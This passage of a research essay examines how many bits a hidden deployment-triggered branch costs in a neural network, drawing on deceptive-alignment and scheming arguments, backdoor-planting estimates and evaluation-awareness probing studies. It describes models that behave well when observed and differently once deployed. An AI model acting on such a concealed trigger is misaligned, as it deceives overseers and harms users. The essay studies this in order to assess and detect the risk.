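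Reusing directions already in the weights leaves even fewer numbers to train. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. The smallest correction is one write vector multiplied by one read vector. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, this takes 16,384 numbers, the same as the single-neuron gate without its threshold. Morris and colleagues point out that the smallest LoRA for all of Llama3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, has about three million numbers. Their method can train as little as one number, because it only mixes directions the weights already contain. Training one number raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school-level word problems by about four percentage points.

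Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, used a version of this method on ten models from four families. They had so few numbers to set that they didn't need gradients, the calculations that normally determine how each weight should change. Their procedure proposed values, measured how many mathematics problems the model then solved, and used the scores to choose the next values. With four numbers or fewer, it generally matched or beat reinforcement learning. Its advantage was clearest in the Qwen models, while most of the others showed little difference between the two methods. A search like this is practical only when there are few possibilities to tell apart, so the result supports the idea that a change of behaviour can have a very short description. These changes are also always on, so they don't show how many bits a gate needs.

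A network may also supply the gate itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a single vector to make a model behave differently when a trigger was present. They added the vector at the last token of every input, with or without the trigger, yet the change in behaviour depended on the trigger, which they had not expected. They suggested an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a network looks up information from earlier in the text. The added vector may change what is looked up from the last token, so that the lookup finds something only if the trigger is present. Accuracy was close to 100% on new examples of the kind used in training, but the behaviour did not generalise to the researchers' broader test. A branch of this type needs no read vector or threshold of its own, so at a width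 of 8,192 it would take 8,192 numbers, half as many as the full gate.

Gates can also share neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) considers a network that has to detect every pair of features that are active together. With one neuron per pair, the number of neurons grows as m^2, where m is the number of features. Instead, each neuron can check whether at least two features in a random subset are active. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both members of a pair then shows whether that pair is active. If few features are active at a time, the number of neurons needs to grow only as m^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Each neuron then serves many gates, so counting a whole neuron toward each gate overstates the gate's description length.

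Adler and Shavit found limits to this sharing. Their gates also detect pairs of features, such as "in deployment" together with "the user wants code". Suppose we want one network design that can compute any list of m′ gates, depending only on how we set its parameters. Each list needs a different setting, so the parameters must have enough bits to distinguish all the lists. With 2²⁰ features there are about 2³⁹ possible pairs, so this takes about 39 bits per gate. In general, the number of parameter bits must grow at least as fast as m′ log m′, and Adler and Shavit construct a network that uses m′ log² m′. The number of bits needed per gate therefore grows at least as fast as log m′, as the length of an address does, and at most as fast as log² m′.

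That figure is an average over a very large number of gates in a network designed to hold them. Adding a single gate to a finished network might take many more bits. Still, the 262,000 bits come from a wasteful way of storing a gate, and no result rules out a description nearly as short as an address.

### A tiny share of the model, but long odds

A trillion parameters at 16 bits each come to 16 trillion bits. The next table compares the three versions of the branch under the simplicity prior. All the figures are illustrative calculations.

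| How the branch is stored | Bits | Share of a trillion-parameter model | Odds against U |
|---|---|---|---|
| As addresses | 42 | 1 in 380 billion | 2^(−42), or 1 in 4.4 trillion |
| As a gate with one-bit weights | 16,400 | 1 in 980 million | 2^(−16,400) |
| As a gate with 16-bit weights | 262,160 | 1 in 61 million | 2^(−262,160) |

All three conditions take up a negligible share of the model, but even the shortest greatly lowers the odds. The share is the number of extra bits divided by the size of the model, while the reduction in odds depends only on the extra bits. A 42-bit branch lowers the odds by the same factor in a model with a million parameters as in one with a trillion, although its share of the smaller model is a million times larger. The fact that a condition takes up almost none of the model therefore does not show that it is likely under a simplicity prior.

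Whether the share or the odds is the right measure depends on why training favours simple models. The explanation Carlsmith finds most compelling is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses, which increases reward. If that is the only reason, the share is the right measure, because the effect depends on how much the freed capacity could improve performance elsewhere, and 42 bits out of 16 trillion could hardly improve anything. The odds are the right measure if training behaves like sampling from a simplicity prior, but whether it does is an open question.

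How much each bit lowers the odds is partly a matter of choice. In Quinlan and Rivest's Bayesian reading of their code, a tree of t bits has a prior weight proportional to (1/(2r))^t, where r > 1 sets how quickly the weight falls. They typically set r to 2, so each extra bit divides the weight by four. The choice of the best tree depends only on the balance between tree bits and exception bits, so changing both rates together makes no difference to it. But the rate for tree bits directly affects the odds of a silent branch, because the branch saves no exception bits to offset the bits it adds. At a factor of four per bit, 42 bits would divide the odds by 2⁸⁴.

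Hubinger uses bits in a similar way at the end of *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. He thinks that training favours deceptive models by default and asks by how many bits. He says that if we are "10 bits underwater", a modest intervention might be enough, such as combining several models. If the gap is 10,000 bits, we may have to fundamentally redesign the training process. Ten bits are a factor of about a thousand, while 10,000 bits are a factor with more than 3,000 digits. Hubinger thinks it is unclear where we are on this scale.

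A silent branch starts at a disadvantage to U, measured on the same scale. A 42-bit disadvantage is large, but other influences could still overcome it. Someone planting a backdoor could do so with 42 training examples on which the branch saves one bit each, or with fewer if U predicts the planted behaviour badly. Overcoming a 262,160-bit disadvantage would take hundreds of thousands of such examples. So it matters a great deal whether the prior measures something like addresses or something like raw weights, even though both are tiny next to the whole model.

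### Adding up all the possible branches

The figure of one in 4.4 trillion is for one particular branch, with a specific feature, polarity and behaviour. As with interchangeable features, the prior weights of different branches add up. The code contains 2 × 2²⁰ × 2²⁰ = 2⁴¹ different branches, each with 2^(−42) times the weight of U, so the policies with exactly one branch together have 2⁴¹ × 2^(−42) = ½ of the weight of U.

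This is no accident of the numbers. The general version, like the example that follows it, is an illustrative calculation. Let p be the prior probability that a policy has a branch, with 1 − p for no branch, and suppose that the prior spreads p evenly over all the possible details. Each particular branch then has probability p/(2NM), and there are 2NM of them:

odds of some branch against none = 2NM × p/(2NM) ÷ (1 − p) = p/(1 − p)

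N and M cancel in the total. If the network had a billion features and a billion behaviours, there would be a million times as many branches to choose from. Specifying a particular branch would therefore take more bits, about 62, and its odds would fall by another factor of a million, leaving the total unchanged. In the code above, p/(1 − p) is ½, so p is one third.

*K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* gives a small example of the same effect. Suppose one program of four bits predicts that the next symbol is 0, and three programs of five bits predict that it is 1. The shortest program has a weight of 1/16, but the other three have a total of 3/32, so 1 is more probable under the prior. Hubinger compares types of model by only the simplest member of each type, and says that this usually approximates the total well under a simplicity prior. The approximation fails for branches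 of equal length, because the simplest branch has 2^(−42) times the weight of U, while all the branches together have half the weight of U.

Many of these branches would change the model's outputs during training, and training would remove them unless they helped. Most of the silent branches, which don't change the outputs during training, would never do any harm. So p/(1 − p) has to be multiplied by s, the share of branches that are silent in training, and by h, the share of silent branches that are harmful. A silent branch is harmful if its condition comes true in use and the behaviour then does damage.

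odds of a harmful silent branch against no branch = p/(1 − p) × s × h

Suppose that one branch in a hundred is silent and one silent branch in a thousand is harmful. The odds are then ½ × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000005, or one in 200,000. That is about 22 million times the odds for a single branch, because about 22 million of the 2⁴¹ branches are silent and harmful. These shares are invented, so the result is not a forecast. The total depends on p, s and h, so the length of an address is a poor guide to it.

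The share s could be very small for single-feature conditions. A network normally learns a feature because it is useful on some training inputs, so the feature must have been active on them. A single-feature condition is silent only if its threshold is higher than any activation the feature reached in training, or if the feature was learned in an earlier stage of training and was never active in the later one.

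The numbers change for conditions that combine two features, because 2²⁰ features form about 550 billion pairs. If 100 features are active on each token (another invented figure), a token contains 4,950 active pairs, and ten million tokens of fine-tuning contain at most 50 billion different ones. More than 90% of the pairs would then never occur in fine-tuning. Naming a pair takes 19 more bits than naming a single feature, but there are 2¹⁹ times as many pairs as features, so the two effects cancel as before. However, most pairs that never occur in fine-tuning will hardly ever occur in use either, and a branch that never fires does no harm. Combining features would therefore raise s and lower h.

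The value of p is also open to argument. One in a million, which amounts to a flag of about 20 bits, is hard to justify for a real network. It treats unconditional policies as the normal case, but a policy like "follow instructions" already includes many useful conditions, such as answering in French if the question is in French. Quinlan and Rivest mention a coding method that learns from what it has already sent, estimating the probability of a 1 as (s₁ + 1)/(t + 2) after t symbols, of which s₁ were 1s. If U already has 1,000 branches justified by the data, the flag added for one more takes about 0.003 bits under this method, and all the policies with one extra branch together weigh 99.8% as much as U. A particular branch would still need its 41 bits for polarity and addresses.

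The weakest assumption is that the prior spreads p evenly over the details. Training might make some features and behaviours much more likely than others. An even spread would then overstate the total probability of the harmful combinations if training makes them less likely than average, and understate it if training makes them more likely.

Carlsmith warns against a related confusion in arguments about schemers. Training can be likely to select some schemer because there are many possible schemers, but this doesn't make any individual schemer's algorithm simple. Similarly, half the weight of U belongs to the hypothesis "there is a branch", but each branch is still 42 bits longer than U. The branches' combined weight therefore matters only if training behaves like a random draw from the prior, not if it always settles on the shortest policy.

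## Does the cost depend on the language in which length is measured?

The same branch takes 42 bits in one code and 262,160 in another, and neither code is obviously the right one. Philosophers know this problem from Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far was green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, and differ only on emeralds that nobody examines before that date.

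C has the same form as "grue". If we replace "green" with "follows instructions", "blue" with B and the date with deployment, "grue" becomes "follows instructions until deployed, then does B". Training data cannot distinguish U from C, just as observations made before the date cannot distinguish green from grue.

Whether grue is more complicated than green depends on which words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", we need a date to define "grue" as "green if examined before the date, otherwise blue" and "bleen" as "blue if examined before the date, otherwise green". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would instead need a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, otherwise bleen".

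The same construction works for policies. Let X be the behaviour of C, and let Y be the reverse, doing B until deployed and following instructions afterwards. In a language with X and Y as basic words, C is "do X", while U is "if deployed, do Y; otherwise do X". If a branch takes 42 bits in both languages, C is 42 bits longer than U in ordinary language and 42 bits shorter in the new one.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider an unknown function that maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range. We know that it maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves, and want to predict its output for 0. The function f(x) = x predicts 0. But x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with the result wrapped around after 18, also fits all three observations, and it predicts 9. The added product is zero at every observed point, so it works like a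 silent branch written in arithmetic.

The three observations are consistent with 19¹⁶ functions, and exactly one nineteenth of these predict each possible answer for 0. The data alone therefore give no reason to prefer one answer over another. Experience with earlier problems does not help, because predicting the next problem from previous ones is itself a learning problem in which the data favor no answer, so some preference among functions has to come from outside the data.

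### Why the invariance theorem does not settle it

A language is universal if it can express every computation. The invariance theorem limits how far two universal languages A and B can disagree about the length of the shortest program for any object x:

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c, where c does not depend on x

To run a B program in A, we can put an interpreter for B in front of it. The interpreter has a fixed length, so the shortest A program is never longer than the shortest B program plus that length. The same holds in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

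For a large object, c hardly matters. If x takes a billion bits and c is 10,000, the two languages agree to within one part in 100,000. But C and U have long descriptions that differ only slightly in length, and each length can shift by up to c. If C is 42 bits longer than U in language A, then by the theorem the difference in language B lies between 42 − 2c and 42 + 2c bits, so U is guaranteed to stay shorter only if c is less than 21 bits. An interpreter for the X and Y language has to define only two words, so a constant of a few dozen bits is enough to reverse the ranking.

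Carlsmith notes that discussions of algorithmic complexity often ignore the constant, and says it is unclear when this is safe. In most learning problems there is a good reason to ignore it. If a predictor takes a weighted mix of the predictions of all programs, its total loss exceeds that of any one program by at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is that program's weight, however long the data are. A badly chosen language makes w smaller, but this adds only a fixed number of bits, which enough data can make up for. No amount of data can make up for it between C and U, so whichever one the language gives more weight at the start keeps its advantage.

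Requiring the language to be universal does not exclude strange choices, so we need some other reason to pick a particular language. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that a universal prior can spread its weight in any way over sequences of any fixed length.

### Learned features as the vocabulary

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest asking how accessible something is to a particular learner instead of looking for an absolute notion of simplicity. They call everything the learner already has its "information vantage point", and measure a piece of information by the length of the shortest pointer to it from there. The text of *Hamlet* is long when written out and shorter as a compressed file. With an internet connection, a one-line download command is enough. For someone who has memorised the play, the pointer can be "Text of Hamlet".

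When we measure description length for a pretrained network, we can take the weights as given. "If deployed" is then short for the same reason that "Text of Hamlet" is short, because it refers to something already available. This also partly answers Goodman, since whether a predicate is basic now depends on which features the network computes rather than on how we like to talk. A network with a detector for green and none for grue needs extra machinery to respond to grue.

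This answer is only partial because researchers also influence which features they find. Templeton and colleagues extracted three lists of features, of very different lengths, from the same model, although the choice of list changes the length of a feature's address by only a few bits.

A larger difficulty is that the vocabulary changes during training. In the invented example from the start, the condition took 5,000 bits before the network had a deployment feature and 20 bits afterwards, although the policy C was the same. So a statement like "C is 20 bits longer than U" is incomplete unless it specifies the stage of training. The lengths also depend on the training data, whereas a prior usually assigns its weights before anyone sees the data. We can still treat the features as fixed for one stage, such as a short round of fine-tuning, and calculate the odds for that stage, but we can't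 use those odds for the whole of training.

A condition's length also depends on whether the network represents it as one feature or several. Suppose a network with a million features computes "in deployment, with a paying customer, and nobody is grading" as a single feature. Its address can be about as short as that of a simpler feature, such as "this text is in French", or about 20 bits. If the network had only the three parts as separate features, the same condition would take three addresses, or about 60 bits.

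In the extreme case, C itself could be a single item in the vocabulary. A network that has read many stories about machines that obey until someone releases them might represent "an assistant that obeys until its release" as one type of character. If it has a similar item for "an obedient assistant", the two policies have equally long descriptions and C's disadvantage disappears. Such a network would be a real example of the X and Y language. The proposal to use learned features as the vocabulary allows this, but whether any network has such an item is an empirical question.

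Only a limited number of composite features can have short addresses. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible 410-page book. It is useless as a source of information because the directions to any one book are as long as the book. Similarly, if a network had a separate feature for every pair of simpler ones, the address of a pair would be about as long as the addresses of its two parts together. Composite features can save many bits only if the network has relatively few of them. Which ones it has depends on what was useful in training.

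### Does gradient descent prefer short descriptions?

The choice of vocabulary matters only if training favours policies with short descriptions. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the training data. This procedure does not explicitly measure the length of a policy's description.

Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of "simple" that people confuse here. Re-writing simplicity is the length of the program that results from rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. C is about one line longer than U by this measure, but the measure depends on the language. Parameter simplicity, which Carlsmith uses in his estimates for goals, doesn't require rewriting the algorithm. Under this measure, C needs whatever parameters the gate uses, although Carlsmith leaves open exactly how to count them. In the trivial sense,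 "simple" just means "probable", so calling U simpler than C gives no reason to expect U.

Carlsmith also describes a view he calls "simplicity realism", on which all such measures imperfectly track one objective quantity. He prefers not to assume it, although he has the impression that different measures often agree. For C and U, agreement about which is longer would not be enough, because the odds depend on how many bits longer it is.

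Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that the trivial sense is hard to avoid. In an efficient language, likely hypotheses have short descriptions, but we can't tell which descriptions are short by asking what sounds simple to us.

They mainly object to the argument that training will probably produce a schemer because so many different goals could motivate scheming. They reply that the same kind of counting would predict that networks only memorise their training examples. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Almost all of the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers on other problems, yet networks generalise to new ones.

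Hubinger objected in the comments that one should count programs rather than functions. If a computer is fed an endless string of random bits, a particular n-bit program appears at the start of a fraction 2^(−n) of all such strings, and the bits after it have no effect. A short rule that generalises is therefore more common than a long program that memorises the examples.

Hubinger thinks the same effect can favor deception. Suppose it takes *a* bits to specify an aligned objective, *l* bits to make an objective long-term, and *b* more bits to specify which long-term objective it is. Any long-term objective will do for deception, so those *b* bits can take any value. Deceptive models are then more common than aligned ones if *l* is less than *a*, even if each complete deceptive objective, at *l* + *b* bits, is longer than the aligned one.

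Belrose answered that this reasoning does not transfer to neural networks, because deep learning searches for the parameters of a single circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, not through programs or circuits of different lengths. Hubinger replied that the argument is easy to adapt to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually makes it that way. He was also happy to count over a network's actual parameters, but thought nobody understood that space well enough to do so effectively.

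Suppose every network has exactly T bits of parameters. If a function requires particular values for n of those bits and works with any values for the rest, 2^(T−n) of the 2^T possible settings compute it. Its share is 2^(−n), just as for a program of n bits. So a bias towards short descriptions is possible even though every network has the same size. But n is now the number of parameter bits that have to be right, and we can't determine how large n is for a gate by reasoning about programs. Belrose's objection therefore doesn't refute the simplicity argument, but it does mean the bit counts have to come from studying networks.

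Belrose and Pope also mention that researchers have found networks to be biased towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change. They think this counts against scheming, which requires a large change in behaviour in response to subtle cues. Here too, the size of a change depends on the representation in which it is measured. A few words in a prompt may be a subtle cue, but if an earlier layer turns them into a strong deployment signal, later layers receive a large change, so a gate on that signal need not be an abrupt function of its input.

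### How often random networks compute simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured the bias directly in a very small system. Their networks took seven bits as input and returned one bit. A function is therefore a list of 128 answers, one for each possible input, and there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew 100 million random parameter settings for a network with ten layers of 40 neurons and recorded which function each setting computed. They measured a function's complexity by how much a standard compression method could shorten its list of answers.

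Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function f with complexity K followed an upper bound of the form

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b)

where a and b are constants. If every function were equally likely, almost all random networks would compute complex functions, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the networks with the strongest bias, the falling probability of each function cancelled this growth, so that all levels of complexity were about equally common.

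To check that this bias explains generalisation, the researchers varied it, using networks in which larger random starting weights weaken the preference for simple functions. They trained these networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance. The strongly biased networks generalised well when the target function was simple. The weakly biased ones did significantly worse, even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely in them as the average function. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

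This is good evidence that networks can favour simple functions without searching over programs of different lengths. It does not establish that each extra bit halves the odds, because the bound falls by a factor of 2^a per bit and K comes from one compression method, although other measures gave similar results. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) concludes that such cases somewhat weaken but do not overturn the argument for preferring simpler hypotheses.

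Networks in practice come from gradient descent rather than random draws. Mingard and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar results in their system. In other experiments, researchers guessed weights at random until a network classified up to 32 training examples correctly, and the result generalised worse than a trained network. Estimates from larger data sets, however, suggested that random sampling would do about as well as training or better.

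Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested whether the amount of data explains the disagreement. They used three small image classifiers with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy, for 30, 300 and 600 training images from two data sets. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the number of training images grew.

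So random networks predict the outcome of training better when there are more data. It is unclear what this implies for a silent branch, because even an enormous training set contains nothing that bears on what happens when the condition is true. If only relevant data matter, a silent branch resembles the case with few images, where the training procedure has more influence.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested the trade-off between the length of a rule and its fit to the data. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. They could use the digit's shape, its colour, or a small watermark at the edge of the image. The colour was easy to use but unreliable. The watermarks were highly predictive, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. The researchers measured the length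 of each rule much as Donoway and colleagues measure excess description length. From this they predicted how many training images networks would need before switching from one feature to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

This supports the idea that networks adopt a longer rule once it saves enough bits on the data. However, the researchers measured a rule's length by how easily networks learn it, so the language is the network's own. That makes sense for predicting what networks do, but it can't be used to measure a silent branch, because it requires training examples on which the rule makes a difference, and a silent branch has none.

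A mathematical result links program length more directly to weight decay, the common practice of pushing weights towards zero during training. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with a fixed number of digits. For these networks, the smallest total size of the weights that can compute a function f is proportional to K(f)/log₂ K(f) when K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes f, is very large. The best possible solution under weight decay is therefore close to the shortest program.

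"Close" here means that the ratio approaches 1 as K(f) grows. For a billion-bit program, a 0.1% error is a million bits, so the theorem is too imprecise to account for a 42-bit branch. The theorem also describes the best possible solution rather than the one training finds. Musat also considered random weights and found that the result does not carry over easily. If the weights are drawn independently in ever larger networks, either networks with small total weights almost never occur, or almost all networks never produce any output.

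### Random weights contain no deployment feature

Mingard, Pakman, Marty and their colleagues studied networks that start from random weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes architecture and initialisation as defining a prior over functions before training. At that point, the network has learned nothing about the world, so it has no deployment feature for a pointer to refer to. A policy that depends on deployment has to build the condition from raw input, which takes 5,000 bits in the invented example instead of 20. A bias against such a policy in random networks therefore does not show that a pretrained network is biased against adding a gate to a feature it already has.

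The chain rule could close this gap if training drew complete networks from a simplicity prior, because only C's extra length given W would then count. But the prior would have to be accurate to within a few dozen bits for networks whose descriptions are billions of bits long. The evidence from random networks consists of upper bounds and rough measures of complexity, mostly for tiny functions. The argument also assumes that training selects the whole network at once, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a model starts with existing features.

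Mingard's experiment also differs from the case of C because C's training data leave out every input on which the condition is true. In the experiment, the training and test inputs came from the same 128 possibilities. A condition such as "the first input bit is 1" is true for half of them, so a random choice of 64 training inputs would practically always include some for which it is true. The training data would then show what the target function does in that case.

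A more relevant experiment would start from a pretrained network. Researchers could make random changes to its weights, keep the changes that don't affect its behaviour in training, and count how often the resulting networks behave differently in deployment. This would measure the bias relative to the features the network has learned, without having to choose a language.

Pretraining could make conditional policies easier to learn. Marty and colleagues suggest that it shortens the description of complex rules, letting networks adopt them with less data, but they did not test this. Ebtekar and colleagues consider it an open question whether the bias in parameter space extends to all short programs, and what it implies for practical training methods. Fine-tuning experiments can test the effect of learned features more directly, because pretrained models already have those features before fine-tuning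 adds a condition.

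## Do neural networks already represent whether they are deployed or observed?

C's condition is short only if the network already has a feature that tracks deployment. Saying that a network "already represents" deployment can mean four things:

- The network has the concept. It can explain what deployment is and how it differs from training.
- The network tracks deployment. For each input, it computes whether that input comes from deployment.
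- The result is readable. A simple function of the activations, such as a weighted sum, recovers it.
- The network uses the result to choose its behaviour.

The argument that the condition adds little description length depends on both tracking and readability. If the network had only the concept, C would also need an instruction for applying it. The network doesn't have to use the result already, because the gate links the feature to a behaviour, and C's extra length includes the gate.

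Most researchers have studied whether models can tell test prompts from ordinary users' prompts, an ability they call evaluation awareness. C has to make a slightly different distinction, between deployment and training. Training data often include conversations with ordinary users, so a feature that separates tests from conversations could be active on many training inputs, where C's branch has to stay inactive.

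### How a linear probe works

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their probes from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts. One prompt in a pair contains the words "You are talking to a real user", and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". For each pair, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token in a given layer and subtracted one set from the other. The subtraction removes whatever the two prompts have in common, and averaging over the pairs reduces differences that are peculiar to one of them:

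v = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "evaluator")

They then scaled v to length 1. A new prompt's score is the sum of its activations, weighted by the entries of v. A high score means the prompt looks more like deployment.

Researchers usually report how well such scores work as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0.2 is as informative as one of 0.8, because reversing the sign of the scores turns one into the other. (The polarity bit in the code for branches does the same job.)

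AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas accuracy also depends on the threshold between "test" and "deployment". A gate needs a threshold too, so a gate that uses the same direction as a probe with a good AUROC may still open at the wrong times.

### What probes have found

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes for all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from six sets of contrasting prompts. They tested the probes on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset labelled "testing" or "deployment". The best probe had an AUROC of 0.829, but it was built from the same dataset. A probe built from separate prompts reached 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length alone 0.584, and a count of special characters 0.598. They chose the best layer by its score on the test questions, so the results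 are somewhat optimistic.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same method to 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. It reported that the probe signal grows with model size according to a power law. However, it tested only one or two sizes from most model families, and its analysis left out the Qwen models, which did not fit the trend.

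*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes per family and found no such law. In the Gemma 2 family the signal weakened as the models grew, and in Qwen 2.5 it went up and down. Manek also asked the models directly whether each question came from a test or from deployment. The table shows six of the 11 models.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
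|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

The smallest Llama model had the strongest probe signal, but its answers were no more accurate than guessing (50%), and it gave usable answers to only 60% of the questions. So a probe can read a distinction from the activations even when the model can't report it.

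Manek also found that the best layer for reading the distinction changed with model size. It was almost at the end of the network in the Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and among the first few layers in those with 14 and 32 billion. This matters for C because a gate can only influence the layers after the one it reads. If the feature becomes readable 97% of the way through the network, few layers are left to compute B, unless the model does so through the text it writes.

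Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, probed 35 open models. Their best AUROC was 0.86, again on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They then tested whether the models used the probe direction by adding it to the activations during processing, a technique called steering. When the models were asked whether they were looking at a test, steering at a single layer changed the AUROC of their answers by at most 0.017.

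Steering at three layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model changed its behaviour, while steering along random directions did not. The share of harmful requests that succeeded moved by 7.5 percentage points, falling when the researchers steered the model towards "deployment" and rising when they steered it towards "evaluation". One would expect the opposite from a model that behaves well only when observed.

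Nguyen and colleagues also found little effect from steering with their probe. They told the model to answer questions about hazardous topics badly on purpose, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering recovered less than 5% of the loss. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%, so the model could respond to information about deployment, but apparently not through the probe's direction at that layer.

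Weak steering results aren't evidence that a condition on deployment needs a long description. Following U doesn't require a deployment feature, so a network that follows U might compute the feature and then ignore it. Adding a gate would make the network's behavior depend on the feature. But steering would also have weak effects if the probe had detected something that only correlates with deployment in the test data.

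Other research also separates recognising a test from acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1 percent in how often they complied with requests. Heidari and colleagues' probes had AUROCs above 0.7 in all six of their models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters. Yet the models showed no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9 percent of their written outputs, and the probe score hardly predicted which outputs did.

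### Deployment, or the look of a test?

Test prompts often have a recognisable format, such as a question with four lettered answers, and a probe might detect only the format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose using four sets of prompts: prompts from standard tests, prompts from ordinary conversations, ordinary requests rewritten in test format, and conversational prompts from a test dataset.

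A probe trained in the usual way, to distinguish standard tests from ordinary conversations, classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten in a rigid test template. It classified none of the conversational test prompts as tests. Rewriting ordinary requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than the style of the language.

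Devbunova then trained a probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label. This probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and none of the conversational test prompts. The result shows that the activations contain information beyond format, but it does not establish that they contain a general deployment feature. The training and test prompts came from the same few datasets, so the probe could have learned to recognise the datasets.

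Nayan and colleagues used Devbunova's prompts to test what models say when asked. The best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622. A Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508, roughly chance, on these prompts. When they paraphrased questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, the same model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original questions kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. This high score is weaker evidence for a deployment feature than it appears, because the probe can use any difference between the two groups of questions that survives paraphrasing, including their topics.

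Larger models may rely less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. Format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than five billion parameters. For models with around 12 billion parameters, the share was about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved remembering known tests or working out the purpose of the prompt. The models' stated reasons may differ from what determined their answers.

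The hardest problem for all these studies is that nobody knows whether a model recognised a particular prompt as a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* by training Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test. They also trained it not to mention the test in its reasoning.

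With no hint in the prompt, the model produced the symbol on 90.8% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but never on HarmBench, a test made up of harmful requests. When the prompt identified the model and said it was being evaluated, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. The model therefore produced the symbol when told it was being evaluated, but otherwise did so mainly when the prompt looked like an exam question.

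Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from the activations that preceded it, using ten linear probes and two other kinds of tool, all built from the original model. None worked reliably, although the trained network must compute something that determines when the symbol appears. So a probe can miss a signal the network can use, and it can also detect a difference that has little to do with deployment.

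Whether a feature is enough for C depends on which inputs activate it, not on what we call it. A format feature would be enough if all the training data looked like exams and all the prompts in deployment looked like conversations. But developers usually train models on conversations too, so C needs a feature that separates deployment from every kind of training data. These studies did not test for such a feature.

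### Measuring a feature in bits

AUROC doesn't show how many bits it takes to read a feature. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that does. It is a two-part code in which the probe is the hypothesis and the labels are the data. The sender and the receiver both have the network's activations, so these add nothing to the length:

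total length = length of the probe + length of the labels given the probe

Voita and Titov measure the total in two ways. With a variational code, the sender transmits each weight of the probe only as precisely as necessary. With an online code, as in the measure by Donoway and colleagues, the sender and receiver both train the probe on the labels already sent, so the sender never has to transmit the probe. The total is then short if the probe learns from few examples.

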